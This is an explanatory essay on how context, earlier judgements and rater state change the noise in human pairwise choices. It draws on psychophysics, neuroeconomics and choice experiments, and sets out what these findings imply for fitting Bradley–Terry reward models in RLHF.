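# How noise in human choice varies with context, and what that means for learning reward from comparisons

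## The standard model: a stable utility and noise of fixed size

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements instead of a goal that an engineer writes down. These judgements are usually comparisons, also called labels, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. The same person may prefer one response in the morning and the other in the afternoon, and two people looking at the same pair often disagree. Developers therefore need a statistical model of how the answers arise. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer comes from a stable value plus random noise of one fixed size.

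A single comparison shows which option won but not by how much, so developers infer the size of the difference from how consistently people choose. If people pick A over B nearly every time, they infer that A is much better, and if the answers split almost evenly, they infer that the two are close. The size of the noise sets the scale for these differences. If it varied with the options shown, earlier judgements or the rater's tiredness, the scale of the inferred values would vary too.

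### From comparisons to a trained system

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the basic RLHF procedure in three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. The developer then collects comparisons of responses and uses them to fit a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Finally, the first model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now part of a longer process that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Lambert still considers it the main way to teach style and other preferences that are hard to put into words.

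That last step uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes the training target as the average score minus a penalty, λ times the distance between the new model's distribution of responses and the old one's. Without the penalty, the language model drifts towards odd responses that the reward model overrates. The best solution to this problem has a simple form:

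new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(score / λ)

With λ = 0.5, a 1-point lead multiplies a response's probability relative to another's by about 7.4, and a half-point lead multiplies it by about 2.7. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, fits the language model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula.

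### Deriving the formula

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the ancestor of this model in 1927. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he supposed that each specimen an observer inspects, such as a sample of handwriting, causes an internal reaction, which he called the discriminal process. An observer who finds one specimen better than another has had two different reactions, "at least on this occasion". The same specimens might cause other reactions on another occasion.

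The utility of option A, written u(A), is a number that represents how much a person values it. At the moment of choice, the person acts on u(A) + e(A), where e(A) is a random error. The person picks A over B when u(A) + e(A) exceeds u(B) + e(B), or equivalently when e(B) − e(A) is smaller than the utility gap u(A) − u(B). The probability of picking A therefore depends only on this gap and the distribution of e(B) − e(A).

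Thurstone's errors were normal. If they are also independent, with standard deviations σ(A) and σ(B), the probability of picking A is Φ(gap / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The Bradley–Terry model needs a different error, the Gumbel or extreme-value distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Write d for the gap. A standard Gumbel error falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). If A's error happens to be x, the person picks A whenever B's error falls below x + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−x−d)). Averaging over all values of x, and substituting t = e^(−x), gives

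P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The log-odds of picking A, log[P / (1 − P)], are then exactly d.

R. Duncan Luce reached the same family of formulas in 1959 without mentioning errors. As Germán Rodríguez recounts, Luce started by requiring the odds of choosing one option over another to be the same whatever else is in the choice set. Economists know the version for many options as the conditional logit, after McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Bradley and Terry had published the two-option case in 1952.

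In practice the choice between normal and Gumbel errors makes little difference. If people pick the better option 73.1% of the time at a certain gap in utility, then at twice that gap the Bradley–Terry formula gives 88.1% and Thurstone's gives 89.1%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) attributes the logistic form's popularity partly to convenience, since it has a closed-form expression that is easy to differentiate.

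### Sensitivity, and what happens when it is wrong

The formula so far has noise of one particular size. To let the size vary, multiply the gap by a sensitivity, β:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(A) − u(B)]))

At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option. As β grows, the person picks the higher-utility option more reliably. Doubling β has the same effect as halving the spread of the errors. Only the product of β and the utilities enters the formula, so comparison labels alone cannot separate β from the scale of the utilities. Developers normally set β to 1 and then ignore it.

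They then fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. For each comparison the loss is

−log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If the chosen response leads by 1 point the loss is 0.31, and if it trails by 1 point the loss is 1.31. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing. When many labels exist for one pair and a share p of them favours A, the loss is lowest at a gap of log[p / (1 − p)].

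Suppose an outside measure has fixed the unit of utility, and A is better than B by 1. People favour A in 73.1% of comparisons at β = 1 and in 62.2% at β = 0.5, where their choices are noisier. A developer who assumes β = 1 computes log(0.622 / 0.378) from the second figure and wrongly concludes that the gap is 0.5.

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order for uses such as picking the best of several samples, because any increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same winner. A β of 0.5 everywhere therefore matters little. Every score comes out half as large, but the order stays the same, and a developer who uses the penalised objective can compensate by halving λ.

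If β is 0.5 for some pairs and 1 for others, the fitted scores can rank responses in the wrong order. For example, three responses have utilities A = 1, C = 0.8 and B = 0, and raters compare A with B and C with B but never A with C. If the first pair is hard to judge, with β = 0.5, and β = 1 for the second, the fitted scores relative to B are 0.5 for A and 0.8 for C. The reward model then ranks C above A. More labels of the same kind make these estimates more precise but don't correct the ranking, and no single choice of λ corrects it either.

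Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public chatbot leaderboards, one of which compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. In a typical reward dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so nobody observes a choice probability such as the 62.2% for any given pair. The reward model has to infer it from labels on other pairs that look similar.

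### The assumptions inside "fixed expression noise"

In the standard account, people make errors while comparing and reporting values they have already formed. This is called expression noise, or late noise, to distinguish it from valuation noise, which enters while the values are still forming. Calling expression noise fixed involves several assumptions, each of which could fail separately.

One assumption of the standard model is that utility stays constant over time. If a rater judges the same pair, A and B, a thousand times over a month, the share favouring A should be the same in the last week as in the first. If that share is 73.1%, any two of the rater's answers match with probability 0.731² + 0.269², or 60.7%, whether they were given a minute or a month apart. If the rater's tastes drift, answers close together in time will match more often than distant ones.

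The model also assumes that β is the same for every pair and at every moment. Equal utility gaps then produce equal choice shares, whether people are comparing jokes or legal memos, at the start of a shift or at its end. This assumption implies a product rule that can be tested: the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If people favour A over B and B over C 73.1% of the time each, both odds are 2.72, their product is 7.39, and people should favour A over C 88.1% of the time. If β fell to 0.5 for the A–C pair alone, that share would be 73.1%, a large violation of the rule. But if β is 0.5 for all three pairs, the shares are 62.2%, 62.2% and 73.1%, and the rule still holds. Testing the rule can therefore reveal noise that differs between pairs, but not a rater who is noisier on every pair.

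Developers have departed from a pure fixed β before. Kaufmann and colleagues report that Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 experiments helped to start modern RLHF, assumed that raters follow the formula 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise. Under that assumption, raters choose the better option at most 95% of the time, however large the gap in utility.

The errors must also be independent. An error on one comparison must have no bearing on the next, and within a pair, a misreading of A must not tend to accompany a similar misreading of B. Thurstone's law, as he restated it in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, allows for dependence within a pair by including a term for the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are normal with equal spread and a correlation of 0.75, their difference has half the spread it would have if they were independent, so the rater behaves as if β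 had doubled. Two drafts of an essay that differ by one sentence might well produce correlated errors, since whatever affects the reading of one also affects the reading of the other. An apparent change in β may therefore be a change in the correlation between errors.

Finally, the standard model requires that the odds between two options not depend on which other options are available. Luce's requirement is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the documentation of the statistics package Stata links it to errors that are independent across options. Near-duplicates can violate it. Suppose a rater values A and B equally and picks each half the time. If a third response is B with one word changed, the logit formula gives each of the three a probability of one third, which keeps A and B at even odds. A rater who sees the two versions of B as the same answer will instead pick A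 half the time and each version a quarter of the time. The odds of A over B are then two to one, and a developer who fits the standard model will estimate A's utility as 0.69 higher than B's, even though the rater values them equally. This cannot happen so directly when raters see only two responses, but some early language-model work asked people to choose among four.

### One person's variability and disagreement between people

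The derivation above describes one person whose perceptions fluctuate. Sun and colleagues give a second reading of the same formula, in which each annotator is perfectly consistent but has a personal bias towards or against each response, and the randomness comes entirely from which annotator gets the question. If the biases follow independent Gumbel distributions with the same spread, both readings give the same Bradley–Terry equation.

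The difference shows up when the same person sees the same pair twice. Fluctuating raters who each choose A 73.1% of the time repeat their own answer 60.7% of the time. Steady raters, 73.1% of whom prefer A and the rest B, always repeat theirs.

Published agreement figures usually measure agreement between different people. Kaufmann and colleagues collect several of these figures. Researchers working on text summarisation agreed with one another in about 73% of cases. In OpenAI's later work on instruction-following, labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, after screening that favoured labelers who agreed with the researchers. If we assume for simplicity that all pairs are equally hard, a 72.6% match rate fits both a group who share one set of values and each pick the better response 83.6% of the time, and a group who always give the same answer to the same pair but are split,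 with 83.6% holding one view and 16.4% the opposite.

These two groups call for different responses from a developer. Extra labels average out the noise when individuals fluctuate, leaving a preference that everyone shares. If people disagree, however, extra labels only measure the size of the majority more exactly, and the reward gap becomes close to a vote count. The gap is zero when half the raters strongly prefer one option and half strongly prefer the other, just as it is when everyone is indifferent. Rawat makes the general point that a single score fitted to pooled labels amounts to a rule for aggregating people's preferences, whether or not anyone chose that rule.

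Pooling can also produce the pattern that would suggest noise varies with context. In one example, all raters have the same utilities, with A ahead of B by 1 and B ahead of C by 1, but half of them have β = 1.5 and half have β = 0.5. Each rater obeys the product rule exactly. In the pooled labels, A beats B 72.0% of the time and B beats C equally often, so the product rule predicts that A beats C 86.9% of the time, but the pooled figure is 84.2%. The shortfall arises because the raters differ in β. A developer who attributed it to something about the A–C pair would be mistaken, since no rater's noise changed from one pair to the next. To tell the two explanations apart, a developer needs labels that record who gave them, with enough from each person to estimate that person's β.

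## Noise in forming a value and noise in expressing it

Even with many labels from one known rater, a developer cannot tell why that rater is inconsistent. The rater's opinion of the responses may change from one reading to the next, or the opinion may stay the same but the labels may not always match it.

Valuation noise is randomness in the value a person forms. Each time they consider option A, they form a value v(A) = u(A) + n(A), where u(A) is their utility and n(A) is a fresh error that averages zero. For example, a rater may spot a factual mistake on one reading and overlook it on the next. Expression noise is randomness in how the person turns those values into a choice. After forming v(A) and v(B), they pick A if v(A) − v(B) + m is positive, where m is another random error. For example, a rater may know that A is better but click on B in haste.

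If all the errors are normal and independent, and each valuation error n has standard deviation s and the expression error m has standard deviation t, the probability of picking A is Φ(gap / √(2s² + t²)). With a utility gap of 1, a person would pick A 76.0% of the time under pure valuation noise with s = 1, pure expression noise with t = 1.41, or a mixture with s = 0.71 and t = 1. A thousand more answers on the same pair would give a more precise estimate of that percentage but would not show how much of the noise came from each source. Thurstone's discriminal processes are valuation noise, whereas the usual account in reward modelling assumes expression noise, but both lead to the same formula.

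To separate valuation noise from expression noise, an experimenter needs a second observation that shares the valuation but not the expression error. Suppose a rater reads a pair once and answers twice from the same impression. The two answers always match if all the noise is in the valuation, but match 63.5% of the time if it is all in the expression. If the rater rereads everything before the second answer, the match rate is 63.5% in both cases. Real raters remember their first answer, so nobody can run the experiment this cleanly. Perception researchers face the same difficulty. In *Dissociating sensory, decisional, and metacognitive noise in perceptual decision making*, Zheng, Shekhar and colleagues (2024) note that different types of noise can mimic each other in conventional tasks. They tried to separate these types with a task in which the same stimulus value could come from either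 of two categories.

### Looking for the noise in the brain

In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019) looked for noise in the brain regions that compute value. They scanned 33 people while each made 108 choices between lotteries. Each trial showed a line on a graph, where each point was a lottery with equal chances of paying x or y tokens. Moving along the line traded x for y at a rate that changed from trial to trial. People had up to 12 seconds to pick a point with a trackball, and at the end the experimenters paid out one trial chosen at random.

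Such choices can contradict each other. Someone who takes lottery P when Q was available, and later takes Q when P was available with tokens to spare, cannot be maximising a single utility function in which more money is better. All 33 people contradicted themselves at least once. The median was 59 contradictions, compared with about 4,570 for simulated choosers who picked points at random, so people were inconsistent but far from guessing.

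To link inconsistency to brain activity, the researchers scored each trial. They found the utility function that best fitted a person's choices, measuring the misfit by how far the budget lines would have to shrink for the function and choices to agree. A trial's inconsistency score was the drop in misfit when they left that trial out and recalculated. Higher scores went with a stronger blood-oxygen signal in the medial prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate and the posterior cingulate, where the signal also rose with the subjective value of the chosen lottery. Inconsistency had no such link with the primary visual cortex, which served as a control, or with the ventral striatum, which earlier studies had tied to value.

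Value regions are more active when people choose against their own values, which Kurtz-David and colleagues explain with a neural random utility model. As in the standard model, each option has a value v plus a random error e, and the person chooses the option with the largest total. The model also assumes that the brain signal follows this total, including the error, and that the errors have a long right tail, as neural activity often does. The person chooses the worse option only when its error is large enough to close the gap in value. With a long right tail, errors that large are very large on average, so the signal is highest on the most inconsistent choices.

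This prediction depends on the shape of the noise. With two options and normal errors of equal spread, the winner's total would be lower on average after an inconsistent choice. With the Gumbel errors of the Bradley–Terry model, the winner's average total would be the same whichever option won, and only the sum of both options' totals would be higher after an inconsistent choice. The scans therefore support noisy valuation only under assumptions about the noise and about what the signal measures.

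The researchers used two extra tasks to check for simpler sources of error. In one, people steered to a marked point on the line, which measures clumsiness with the trackball. In the other, they steered to a given pair of numbers. Neither kind of imprecision correlated significantly with a person's overall inconsistency (r = 0.14 and r = 0.11), though a modest correlation could easily go undetected in a sample this small. The main result also depends on the scoring method. When the researchers scored trials by counting violations, no brain region stood out, which they attributed to 73.4% of trials scoring zero.

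Even a firm link to value regions wouldn't fully separate noise in forming values from noise in comparing them, because the model's error term covers both. The researchers also allow that wandering attention or a change of strategy could cause the variability. The study makes valuation noise more plausible, but it doesn't measure how much of a person's inconsistency comes from it.

### Dividing by the values on offer

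The distinction matters more if the brain rescales values according to what else is available. The best-known proposal is divisive normalization, which neuroscientists first used to describe the senses. *A divisive model of evidence accumulation explains uneven weighting of evidence* gives the simple form, in which a neuron's response is its own input divided by a constant plus the sum of all the inputs. Applied to choice, with a constant of 1, it becomes

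normalized value of A = u(A) / (1 + sum of the utilities of all options on offer)

For a pair worth 4 and 2, the divisor is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, so the normalized values are 0.571 and 0.286, a gap of 0.286. For a pair worth 10 and 8, the divisor is 19 and the gap shrinks to 0.105, although the original gap is 2 in both cases. If each normalized value then gets independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the person picks the larger result, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.141. The person therefore orders the first pair correctly with probability Φ(0.286 / 0.141), or about 98%, and the second with probability Φ(0.105 / 0.141), or about 77%.

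If the noise comes before the division, the pairs no longer differ, because dividing two noisy values by the same positive number cannot change which is larger.

| Values on offer | Correct, with noise of 0.1 added after division | Correct, with noise of 1 added before division |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 97.8% | 92.1% |
| 10 and 8 | 77.2% | 92.1% |
| 10 and 8, with a third item worth 5 on display but out of stock | 72.2% | 92.1% |

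The constant and the noise levels are invented, so the table only illustrates the mechanism. In the standard model's terms, division followed by fixed expression noise makes the sensitivity β proportional to 1 / (1 + sum). It is 2.7 times as high for the pair (4, 2) as for (10, 8). The second pair is the first with 6 added to both utilities, which makes no difference in the Bradley–Terry model. If raters worked this way, two excellent responses would be harder to rank than two mediocre ones with the same gap, and labels would become noisier as a developer's models improved.

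Recordings from monkeys support the idea that the brain represents value in relative terms. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, found that neurons in the parietal cortex encode an option's value relative to the other available options. This may not always hold. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports that divisive normalization, a form of relative coding, described neurons in that region well when monkeys chose freely between lotteries, but poorly when only one of the two options could pay out.

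### The disputed effect of a third option

Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2013), in *Rationalizing Context-Dependent Preferences*, worked out how normalization should affect choices. The size and make-up of the choice set should make people's choices more random and make them less likely to choose the better option. The usual test adds a third, inferior option and measures relative accuracy, which is how often people choose the best option when they choose one of the top two. Under Luce's independence requirement, adding the third option should not change relative accuracy.

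Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013) ran this test in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making* by varying the value of the least preferred of three options. Relative accuracy between the other two fell as the third option's value rose. The out-of-stock item also lowers accuracy in the table.

Later work has not settled the matter. Gluth, Kern and colleagues (2020), in *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives*, attribute the influence of extra options to attention rather than divisive normalization. According to *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, a better third option harms choices in some experiments and helps in others, and some of the effects failed to replicate or changed direction on re-analysis.

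Shen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Early versus late noise differentially enhances or degrades context-dependent choice*, suggest that context can make choices more or less accurate, depending on the type of noise. In their simulations, context improved accuracy when the noise came early and reduced it when the noise came late. They then tested people, varying early noise through uncertainty about the options' values and late noise through time pressure. The two manipulations produced separate positive and negative context effects, as the simulations had predicted.

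The harm under late noise follows directly from the division. The improvement under early noise needs another explanation, because dividing all the noisy values by the same number doesn't change their order. Competition with the third option can explain it. Suppose the original two options are worth 1 and 0, every option has normal valuation noise with a standard deviation of 1, and there is no division. Relative accuracy is 76.0% without a third option, 77.6% with a third option worth 0, and 79.7% with one worth 1. To be chosen, either of the original two must now beat the third as well, and the weaker one needs a much luckier draw to do so. It therefore loses a larger share of its wins than the stronger one does.

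Even this depends on the tails of the noise. Normal tails thin out quickly enough to produce the improvement, but with Gumbel errors relative accuracy doesn't change. This calculation is separate from Shen and colleagues' simulations, and other features could also raise accuracy, such as a divisor with different noise for each option.

When raters see only two responses, there is no third option for either to beat, so accuracy cannot improve in this way. Accuracy could still fall under late noise, because the two responses themselves enter the divisor. But the evidence from two-option choice is limited. *Adaptive Value Normalization in the Prefrontal Cortex Is Reduced by Memory Load* describes two such studies in which signals in the prefrontal cortex adapted to context but choices and response times showed no effect of this.

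### Why a brain might rescale values

Glimcher, in *Efficiently irrational* (2022), argues that rescaling is a sensible way to save energy. The brain uses about 400 of the roughly 2,000 kilocalories a person eats in a day. If ten times the precision needed ten times the energy, a person would have to find another 3,600 kilocalories a day, which would be a greater burden than making an occasional second-best choice. Evolution should therefore favour a brain that is imprecise but uses its limited precision well.

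A neuron makes the best use of its limited precision by concentrating it on the values a person is likely to meet. Glimcher compares two imaginary neurons that are equally noisy. One has a response that climbs steeply over the common rewards, and when it fires at half its maximum rate, the reward must lie between 13 and 17. The other responds in a straight line across the whole range, and at the same firing rate the reward could be anywhere from 20 to 43. Theorists who derived the best trade-off between information and energy use arrived at the same family of formulas as divisive normalization. In the full version of divisive normalization, the constant in the divisor also follows recently encountered values, so sensitivity depends on past rewards as well as present options.

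The argument explains why noise might vary with context, but it doesn't establish that people use this particular formula. Which code is efficient depends on the values in the environment. The Neuroeconomics Lab lists a 2022 paper by Bucher and Brandenburger on divisive normalization as an efficient code for Pareto-distributed environments, in which small values are common and very large ones rare. It also lists a 2023 paper titled *Choosers Adapt Value Coding to the Environment, But Do Not Attain Efficiency*. Glimcher himself calls the evidence on third options more controversial than the rest.

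### Evidence for a range rule

A rival rule locates each value between the lowest and highest in its context:

range-normalized value = (R − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

where R is the reward. The number of options doesn't matter. Bavard, Palminteri and Kahnt (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, set the two rules against each other in eight experiments with 500 participants in total. People first learned by trial and error how much various symbols paid. Some symbols appeared in pairs, with average payoffs of 14 and 50, for example, and others in threes, such as 14, 32 and 50. In a later phase people chose between all possible pairs of symbols without feedback, which revealed the value they had attached to each.

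The range rule gives the symbol worth 50 a value of 1 in both of those groups, because it is the best in each. Simple division by the sum gives it a value of 50/64, or 0.78, in the pair but 50/96, or 0.52, in the group of three. Divisive normalization therefore predicts that people will like the symbol less if they learned about it alongside two others instead of one. But the best symbols from groups of three were, if anything, slightly more popular than those from pairs.

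The researchers fitted each model to the learning phase and used it to predict the later choices. In the first set of experiments, with 150 people, the average log-likelihood was −117 for the range rule, −143 for division and −275 for a model with no normalization (closer to zero is better). The range rule also predicted best in a second set of 150 people. It needed a correction, however, because people valued the middle symbol in a group of three at close to the lowest. Bavard and colleagues therefore raised the normalized value to a power that averaged about 3, which gives a symbol halfway up the range a value of about 0.13 instead of 0.5.

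These results are strong evidence against simple divisive normalization in learning from rewards. They are weaker evidence about raters who read two responses and judge them on the spot, because most earlier work on divisive normalization concerned options that people could inspect directly. They also show that context can change the values people retain as well as the noise around them. People chose the symbol worth 50 less often if they had learned about it next to one worth 86.

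### When there may be no separate values to compare

Divisive and range normalization both assume that a person forms a value for each option and then compares the values. In *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, Mezzadri and Woodford (2026) tested that assumption with 112 participants, who saw seven pairs of numbers in quick succession and judged whether the left or the right sequence had the higher average. They kept the numbers in each sequence the same and changed only which left and right numbers appeared together.

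For example, let the left sequence be 15, 26, 37, 48, 59, 70, 81 and the right one 13, 24, 35, 46, 57, 68, 79. The left total is higher by 14. If the numbers appear in this order, the left number is 2 higher in every pair. If the 13 moves to the end of the right sequence, the left number is 9 lower in the first six pairs and 68 higher in the last. The totals haven't changed, so a person who values each sequence separately should do equally well with either order.

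In the experiment, people were right 74% of the time when the paired numbers were close and 52–53% when they were further apart. Noise that depends only on the size of the numbers in each sequence cannot explain this difference, and neither can dividing each total by the sum of both, because the sizes and totals were the same in both cases. People must have been comparing the sequences pair by pair.

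One explanation is that noise grows with the difference within each pair. If each difference in the example carries independent normal noise with a standard deviation four times its size, the first arrangement gives 75% correct choices and the second 52%. Another explanation is distortion. For example, someone who only counts how many pairs each side wins will consistently choose the right-hand sequence in the second arrangement, which is the wrong choice. Mezzadri and Woodford found signs of both. Among the uncombined models, a distortion model was the best fit for the largest number of people, but models with variable noise reproduced the accuracy figures better. A combination of the two fitted most people best.

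The task differs greatly from reading two essays, since each pair of numbers stayed on screen for less than a second. But if raters do compare responses feature by feature, valuation noise becomes hard to separate from expression noise, because raters start comparing before they finish valuing either response. The noise would then depend partly on how similar the two responses are and how easily their parts can be matched.

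### What survives if divisive normalization is wrong

The case for context-dependent noise doesn't rest on the divisive formula. Suppose the brain divides utilities by some positive number S that depends on context, and noise of fixed size comes afterwards. With Gumbel errors, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

β₀ × [u(A) − u(B)] / S

where β₀ is the sensitivity when S is 1. The effective β is β₀ / S, so it changes whenever S does. Under divisive normalization S is a constant plus the sum of the values, and under the range rule it is the maximum minus the minimum. If all the noise comes before the division, S cancels out and a fixed β can still be right, provided that the valuation noise has the same spread for every response.

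Range normalization and divisive normalization predict different effects of context. With noise of 0.1 after range normalization, people order a gap of 2 correctly 92% of the time when values span a range of 10, and 76% when they span 20. Adding a mediocre option inside the range doesn't change these rates, whereas under divisive normalization it lowers sensitivity. If the range came only from the two responses on screen, the better one would always have a value of 1 and the worse one 0, and people would find every pair equally easy. A range rule for comparisons must therefore include some memory of earlier responses.

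A range that stays constant through a session only rescales the reward model's scores for that session, but an S that differs between pairs can make the model rank responses in the wrong order. For example, four responses to one prompt might have utilities A = 10, C = 8, D = 3 and B = 0, with β₀ = 4 and S equal to 1 plus the sum of the pair's utilities. Raters would then prefer A to B 97.4% of the time, D to B 95.3% and C to D 84.1%. If those are the only pairs in the dataset, the Bradley–Terry model adds the log-odds along each chain and places A 3.64 above B but C 4.67 above B, so the reward model ranks C above A. If raters had compared C directly with B instead of through D, the model would have placed C 3.56 above B and correctly ranked it below A.

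## How earlier judgements and the rater's state change later ones

Raters judge most pairs after they have already judged many others. The earlier pairs may change what a rater expects of a response, how well the rater tells good responses from bad ones, or what the rater wants. A long session may also tire the rater. If a rater sees the same pair again and answers differently, a developer who sees only the labels cannot tell which of these things happened.

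### Four reasons for a different answer

A rater's sensitivity may adapt to the options, rewards and judgements they met before the present comparison. If so, the rater still prefers the same response but picks it more or less reliably. The share of answers favouring that response moves towards or away from 50% but stays above it.

Alternatively, the rater's reference point may shift. People often judge a thing by how far it is above or below what they expect, so a decent response can look poor after a run of excellent ones. If the reference point is r, the rater compares u(A) − r with u(B) − r, so r cancels and the choice share stays the same. If the rater scored responses one at a time, r would not cancel, and a higher r would lower the scores.

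The cancellation fails if shortfalls count for more than surpluses. Suppose they count double, and the rater judges accuracy and warmth separately. Response A has 6 points for accuracy and 2 for warmth, while B has 4 and 5. With both reference points at 0, the rater prefers B by 9 to 8. After a run of very accurate responses, the reference point for accuracy rises to 6. A now scores 0 + 2 = 2, and B, which falls 2 points short on accuracy, scores −4 + 5 = 1. The rater now prefers A, although only the reference point for accuracy has changed.

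A tired rater may become less sensitive to differences between responses on every pair, or may read most pairs properly and click at random on the rest. A distressed rater may lean towards comforting responses, which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of choosing them but doesn't change β. These effects should fade once the rater recovers.

Finally, the rater's utility itself may change. A rater who learns that confident responses often hide mistakes may stop liking them. The majority answer can then reverse, and the new preference lasts.

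If A leads by 1 in a pair and β starts at 1, the rater picks A 73.1% of the time. The table shows what happens on a later showing if the rater has forgotten the first answer.

| What changes in between | Later chance of picking A | Chance that the two answers match | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.1% | 60.7% | None |
| β halves | 62.2% | 55.7% | Evenly matched pairs stay at 50% |
| The reference point moves equally for both responses | 73.1% | 60.7% | Scores for single responses rise or fall |
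| The rater tires and answers at random 30% of the time | 66.2% | 57.5% | Rest restores the old share |
| The utility gap reverses | 26.9% | 39.3% | The new majority persists |

Apart from the reversal, the match rates are close together. With 75 repeated pairs, a rate of about 60% has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, which is more than the difference in match rate between an unchanged rater and one whose β has halved.

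Different causes can also produce the same choice rates on a single pair. If distress shifts a rater's log-odds by 0.5 towards B, the chance of picking A falls to 62.2%, the same as if β had halved. A pair with equal utilities would distinguish the two explanations, because the chance of picking A would stay at 50% if β halved but fall to 37.8% under the shift.

### Choices after more and less varied rewards

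*Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* (Zimmermann, Glimcher and Louie, 2018) reports the clearest test of adapting sensitivity. Two rhesus monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices over 69 daily sessions. Coloured squares showed the type and amount of juice on each side, and the monkey chose by looking at one of the squares.

About 40% of trials were test trials, which were the same throughout and offered a fixed amount of one juice against one of five amounts of the other. The remaining trials set the background, with amounts that varied little in one half of each session and widely around the same average in the other half. If only the two options on screen mattered, the monkeys would have chosen in the same way on test trials in both halves.

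Both monkeys chose more consistently when the background varied little. Their choice curves, which plot the chance of picking a juice against the amount on offer, were steeper on average (p = 0.012 for one animal and 0.036 for the other). The indifference points, where a monkey picks each juice half the time, did not change significantly. An adapting β predicts this pattern. If the monkeys had come to like one juice more, their indifference points would have moved.

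The effect varied a lot from day to day, and in a minority of sessions it was absent or reversed. To explain this, Zimmermann and colleagues built a model with two linked circuits that both use divisive normalization. The slow circuit builds up activity over many trials. The fast circuit responds to the current options, and its divisor includes both its own activity and the slow circuit's. A run of large rewards therefore increases the divisor on the next trial, which lowers sensitivity.

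The researchers fed the model the sequence of offers from each session but did not label the halves. The model reproduced the average effect and some of the daily variation. The correlation between the model's effect and the monkey's was 0.45 for one animal and 0.31 for the other, so the model accounted for about 21% and 10% of the variance. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, because the researchers chose the slow circuit's time constant to fit each animal best. Still, the fit fell significantly when they shuffled the order of the offers, which suggests that the recent sequence mattered.

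The best time constants were 60 and 75 seconds, or 24 to 30 trials at the monkeys' pace of one every 2.5 seconds. Circuits with much shorter or longer time constants did not predict which sessions would show a large effect.

### Expectations as a reference point

Rigoli, Mathys and colleagues (2017), in *A unifying Bayesian account of contextual effects in value-based choice*, explain the influence of past options without divisive normalization between neurons. In their theory, a person keeps an estimate of the average reward in the current setting and values each new reward by how much it changes that estimate:

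value = gain × (R − μ), where gain = σ_C² / (σ_C² + σ_R²)

R is the reward and μ is the average the person expects. σ_C² measures how unsure the person is about that average, and σ_R² measures how widely individual rewards vary around it. If both variances are 1, the gain is 0.5. A reward of 8 then has a value of 1.5 when the person expects 5, and −1 when the person expects 10. Earlier experiments from the same laboratory fit this pattern, as people's choices implied that they valued the same reward more in blocks with a lower average.

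If a person measures both options against the same reference point μ, then μ cancels and the difference in value is the gain times the difference in reward. The gain therefore acts as β. When σ_R² rises from 1 to 4, the gain falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so more varied rewards make choices noisier, as they did for the monkeys. The monkey experiment supports the idea that sensitivity adapts, but it doesn't by itself show that division between neurons is the cause.

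Rigoli and colleagues also assume that people consider options one at a time and update their expectation after each. Suppose two responses are both worth 8, the rater expects 5, and both variances start at 1. The first response the rater considers has a value of 1.5. The rater then expects 6.5 and is surer of it, so the gain drops to one third and the second response has a value of only 0.5. At β = 1, the rater picks the first response 73.1% of the time. If both responses were worth 2, the rater would pick the first only 26.9% of the time.

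Rigoli and colleagues assume that the order is random, so its effect looks like ordinary noise. A rater who always reads the left-hand response first would instead favour the left after a run of poor responses and the right after a run of excellent ones. This follows from the formula and is not a finding about raters. But it means a shifting reference point can affect comparisons even when surpluses and shortfalls count equally.

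*The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* describes a 2025 experiment that directly measured how much people valued options before they made any choices. One version had 30 people in a laboratory and the other had 68 online. In each of 48 rounds, people learned what three coloured coins were worth by seeing each coin's reward three times as a cloud of moving dots. The best coin was worth 50 or 55, the second-best was worth 5 less, and the third was worth either 18 or 40. People reported each coin's value on a slider, then chose between the coins in pairs and threes.

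People reported lower values for both of the better coins when the third coin was worth 40 instead of 18. They reported these values before making any choices, so the distortion must have arisen while they were learning or recalling the values. But the third coin's value did not change, on average, how accurately they chose between the two better coins. With both versions pooled, the data were about nine times as likely if the third coin's value had no average effect on accuracy as if it had one. Whether the third coin was on offer during the choice also made no difference.

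A common shift in reference point would produce this combination of lower ratings and unchanged average choices. Although the average didn't change, some people chose better when the third coin was worth 40 and others chose worse. Each person's tendency was much the same whether the third coin was present or absent (r = 0.90 and 0.92 in the two versions).

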